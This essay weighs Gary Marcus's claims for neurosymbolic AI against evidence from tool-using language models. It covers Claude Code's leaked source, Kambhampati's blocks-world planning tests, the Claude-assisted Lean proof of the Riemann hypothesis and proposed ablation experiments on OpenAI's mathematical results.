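Marcus took such remarks as a sign that the field was coming to agree with him. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (December 2025), he called the belief in scaling the dominant view of the previous half decade. It did dominate investment, but most researchers seem never to have held it. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, five in six language researchers rejected a strong version. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly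 academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The surveys used different questions and different groups, so they can't show a trend. A respondent could also have given the majority answer in either survey and still expected AI to prove famous theorems.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in the opposite direction to Sutskever. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

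Patel stated his old view, his new one and the evidence that changed his mind, with dates. Whether he revised his view by the right amount depends on what else could explain the mathematical results of 2026. Suppose those results were 90% likely if AI was improving quickly at everything, 80% likely if it was improving quickly only where software can check the answers, and 10% likely if progress had generally plateaued. They would then be strong evidence against a plateau but would barely favor the first explanation over the second. His forecast about AI research is therefore better supported than his forecast about every field, because software can measure whether a new training method works. Equally fast progress in a field such as history, where software can't check the answers, would be much better evidence for the broader forecast.

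## Do tools and proof checkers vindicate symbolic AI?

Gary Marcus attributes part of AI's recent progress to software that can check answers. For decades he has urged engineers to build neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logical tools. Language models now run programs and write proofs that computers check, and Marcus counts their successes as support for his position. Whether he is right depends on what he claimed and on which part of each system solves the difficult problems.

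### What Marcus proposed

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that a mind needs variables and operations on them, so that someone who knows that y = 3x + 2 can work out y for a value of x they have never seen. He thought it also needs structured representations, which distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse", and separate records for individuals and kinds.

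In his 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Gary Marcus suggested combining deep learning, which was good at classifying perceptual data, with symbolic systems, which were good at inference and abstraction. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" recommended such hybrids again.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that companies had quietly taken the advice to combine neural networks with symbolic tools. OpenAI's o3 could write a Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. ChatGPT without the interpreter put the non-word "RCRCT" in a small crossword grid, while o3 built valid grids by writing code. Marcus was most pleased with the results of xAI's Grok 4 on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them.

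The tools clearly helped, although they included web search, which is not symbolic reasoning. Marcus also deserves credit in his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2018 compared building hybrid neural-symbolic systems to adding electricity to a gas engine instead of making an electric car. That comparison now looks like poor engineering advice, because most leading chatbots can run programs.

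### Three things called neurosymbolic

People use "neurosymbolic" for at least three arrangements, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

- **Symbols inside the network.** The network's own activations work like variables and structured expressions.
- **Tools that the network calls.** The network writes a program or a formal proof, and separate software runs or checks it.
- **Ordinary software around the network.** A conventional program passes text to the network, carries out its requests and stops it when the user presses a key.

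The 2001 book was about what happens inside a mind, so a Python interpreter outside the network hardly tests its theory. A better test is to look for something like variables in the network's activations. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave language models sentences saying that Alice lived in one country's capital and Bob in another's. They found that the models marked each person and the matching place with related patterns of activation. When they swapped these patterns, the models switched their answers about who lived where. This is much better support for the 2001 theory than anything o3 does with Python, though the models learned the mechanism from text, and Marcus had suspected that people are born with theirs.

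Marcus's 2018 proposal predicted that hybrids would be useful, but it assigned inference to the symbolic component. When o3 uses Python, the neural network identifies that a problem needs a program, writes the program and interprets the output, while the Python interpreter executes the instructions exactly. The network does much of the work that Marcus had assigned to the symbolic component.

Every language model relies on some ordinary software. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure language model, yet it could write a sentence only because a conventional program repeatedly chose a token and fed it back in. If a loop like that makes a system neurosymbolic, the theory can't fail, because nobody will ever build a system without one. François Chollet uses a stricter definition, which counts a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, and he says this usage is universally accepted. It may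 be, but we can't tell from a definition whether the language model or the interpreter is responsible for the system's success.

Andrew Lampinen, who studies both AI and human cognition, sees the same systems as a fulfilment of connectionism, the tradition that explains thought by neural networks. The idea goes back at least to a 1986 chapter that Hinton co-wrote with David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky and James McClelland. They pointed out that people can't see the answer to a long multiplication at once, so people write the digits down and work through it in small steps, looking at the page as they go. On this view, the symbols are on the paper, and a network only needs to learn how to use them.

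This describes o3 and its interpreter rather well, but the connectionists of 1986 did not say when networks would learn to use tools, or which ones, so they can't claim a successful forecast either. The two readings lead to different predictions. If networks lack something that symbols supply, they should keep showing the same weakness when their tools are taken away. If networks learn to use symbols as people do, they should need less help from hand-written software as they improve.

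### The if-statements in Claude Code

In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent was that advance. He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line piece of its code with 486 branch points, which he described as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and called this a massive vindication.

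Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a program that fails a test. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The software sends the network the request and a list of available tools.
2. The network writes a reply, which may include an instruction in a fixed format, such as an instruction to open a certain file.
3. The software recognizes the format, checks that the user allows the action, and carries it out.
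4. The software adds the result to the text and calls the network again. This continues until the network replies without an instruction.

Programmers who read the leaked code said print.ts handles this loop along with interruptions, usage limits, logins and plug-ins. Explicit rules suit these jobs, since permission to delete a file, for example, shouldn't depend on a network's guess. But the network works out why the test fails and what to change.

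We can test how much the rules contribute by keeping them fixed and changing the network. In 2025 the SWE-bench team, which maintains a test made from real software bugs, published an agent with only about 100 lines of code. It fixed about 22% of the bugs with GPT-4o as its network and about 74% with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's symbolic part, which is much simpler than print.ts, was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the network.

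Marcus can cite a result that supports his view. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on Chollet's games when Zeng and colleagues had it write each game's rules as a program, so explicit symbols evidently helped a great deal. By September, however, GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly with only its developer's memory features, so a better network had made most of that help unnecessary, at least on those games.

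### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, and should work with external symbolic verifiers. A language model uses the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. He concluded that it can't be searching through possible plans, and must be retrieving something that resembles plans it has seen.

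His group tested this with toy blocks. A model might start with C on A and B beside them, and have to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It could move only one block at a time, and only if nothing was on top of that block. The group also made a version that gave the actions misleading names such as "attack" and "feast". The logic was identical, so a system that really planned should have done about as well on both versions.

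| Valid plans | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | under 1% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The collapse in GPT-4's performance was strong evidence that it relied on retrieval. The group also tested 50 people on the ordinary version, and 78% found a valid plan. In another experiment, GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems alone, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when a conventional program checked them and reported the errors. With the misleading names, GPT-4 solved only about 10% even with an external checker.

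A simple formula explains why. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A checker can make a fairly good guesser dependable, but it can't do much for one that almost never guesses right. If each guess has a 40% chance of being right, five attempts succeed 92% of the time, but if the chance is one in 10,000, five attempts raise it only to about one in 2,000.

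When o1 came out in September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested it within weeks and reported a large improvement, but found that it solved only about 24% of problems that needed 20 to 40 steps and often produced plans for problems with no solution. A conventional planning program solved the standard problems perfectly in a fraction of a second. The group classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so in their view it did not refute the claim about language models.

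This reply has some merit, because the original argument depended on a fixed amount of computation, and o1 can write more before answering a harder problem. But that argument was already shaky for GPT-4, which could also write out steps. Reasoning models are the same type of network, trained differently, so Kambhampati can still say that learning to predict text is not enough for planning, but not that this type of network is unable to plan.

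Later results make it harder to defend the claim that networks can't plan. Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-5 solved about as many competition planning problems as LAMA, a respected conventional planner, though it solved about a quarter fewer when they obscured the names in the problems. The advice to use a verifier has held up much better. It also describes how AI came to prove mathematical theorems better than Marcus's 2018 proposal does.

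### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Levent Alpöge had been doing mathematics with Claude for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account and gives its timeline as October 6, when OpenAI released a related argument, to November 16. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, for example by suggesting the length of a chain of transformations, called theta lifts, that the argument needed.

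Alpöge and Claude also wrote the argument in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, its kernel, which has to accept every proof. Breitner had written an additional checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and several other checkers, and used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not something that only looked like it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

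These programs make the proof trustworthy, but none of them could have found it. Lean has commands that fill in routine steps, and a model can use its error messages to find which step to repair. It is not public how much Claude relied on these features. Still, Lean had been available to everyone for years, and the hypothesis stayed unproved until a neural network and a mathematician produced a proof for it to check.

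Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but said that people were misreading it. AI had not produced the proof alone, and as far as he could tell it could not have. Alpöge and Claude had also relied on Lean, which Marcus calls a special-purpose symbolic AI system, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

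Marcus is right about the human guidance and about how unusual mathematics is. Mathlib is his best evidence, because it is human knowledge in symbolic form and the proof builds directly on it. But the new proof is about eight times as long as Mathlib, and a language model wrote most of it. Human guidance is also not symbolic AI, so giving Alpöge more credit leaves less for Lean. Marcus added that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof, although Alpöge's statement describes some.

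The comparison with Deep Blue is odd for a defender of symbols. Deep Blue was almost entirely symbolic, and its designers had tuned its rules for chess. Claude also writes software and answers questions about history, so the specialized parts of the system are Lean and Mathlib. Marcus had argued in April that symbolic code made Claude Code a breakthrough that "changes everything", and in November that symbolic tools were a reason to expect little from the proof outside mathematics. Both could be true, since a loop that runs programs is useful in more places than a library of theorems. But anyone who uses a theory both to claim credit for a success and to explain why that success doesn't matter needs to say what would count against the theory.

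Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who agreed that the methods depend on being able to test answers but drew the opposite lesson. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including work on AI itself. He also noted that forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof around 2035, so Marcus was not the only person surprised. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, was more concerned with what people would learn from the proof. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. That is a fair complaint about 17 million lines of Lean, but it concerns human understanding rather than whether Claude reasoned.

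### OpenAI's undisclosed procedure

The mathematics that OpenAI released in October is harder to attribute to human guidance, because most of the results came from a single prompt. The next day, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had not said how its system worked. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model had written a whole proof before Lean checked it or had used Lean repeatedly while writing it. Marcus wrote that the result might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever".

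This response was better than his November one. He named two explanations and said the evidence did not yet favor either. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate. Outsiders soon estimated it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Only 42% of the solutions came with a complete Lean proof. Only ten solutions came with the prompts, so the procedure remained mostly secret.

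Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had. That record supports Kambhampati's advice about verifiers, but it doesn't show that the model needed Lean to find the proofs.

### Taking out one part at a time

Results from the mathematical olympiad serve as a rough, unplanned ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much the rest can do without it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and its partner AlphaGeometry scored 28 points out of 42, after people had translated the problems into formal language. Marcus counts both systems as neurosymbolic. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 working in ordinary language, without Lean. So Lean is not necessary at that level, but the networks had also improved since 2024, and olympiad problems are much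 easier than the Riemann hypothesis.

A proper experiment would give every version of the system the same problems and the same computing budget. OpenAI could use 1,000 new problems like those on its list, so that no model has seen the answers. If the October success rate held, the full system would solve about 93 of them. Comparing that result with the other versions' results should then help distinguish between the explanations.

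| Version | If Lean supplies most of the ability | If the network supplies most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current network, using Lean throughout | About 93 | About 93 |
| Current network, with Lean only grading the finished proofs | Very few | Most of the 93 |
| Older network, using Lean throughout | Most of the 93 | Very few |

Whoever translates the proofs into Lean for grading must not repair any gaps. The researchers should count how many wrong proofs each version submits as correct. Kambhampati's view implies that this number will rise sharply without Lean, even if the number of correct proofs hardly changes. To measure the effect of human guidance, the researchers could randomly split the problems the model failed to solve alone, have mathematicians work with it on one half for a few weeks, and let it keep trying alone on the other half.

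Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so each version in the table might cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A smaller experiment would cost less but be much less informative, because with only 100 problems, a fall from nine solutions to six could easily be chance.

The table doesn't cover a possibility Marcus has raised, that a network that needs no tools today may have learned from millions of proofs that Lean checked during its training. To test this, a company would have to train two otherwise identical networks, one with Lean-checked proofs and one without, and give both the same problems in ordinary language. If the network trained without Lean solved only five problems and the other solved 80, Marcus could fairly say that the second network had learned to do mathematics from symbolic software. If both solved about 80,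 he should stop crediting Lean for the network's ability to find proofs.
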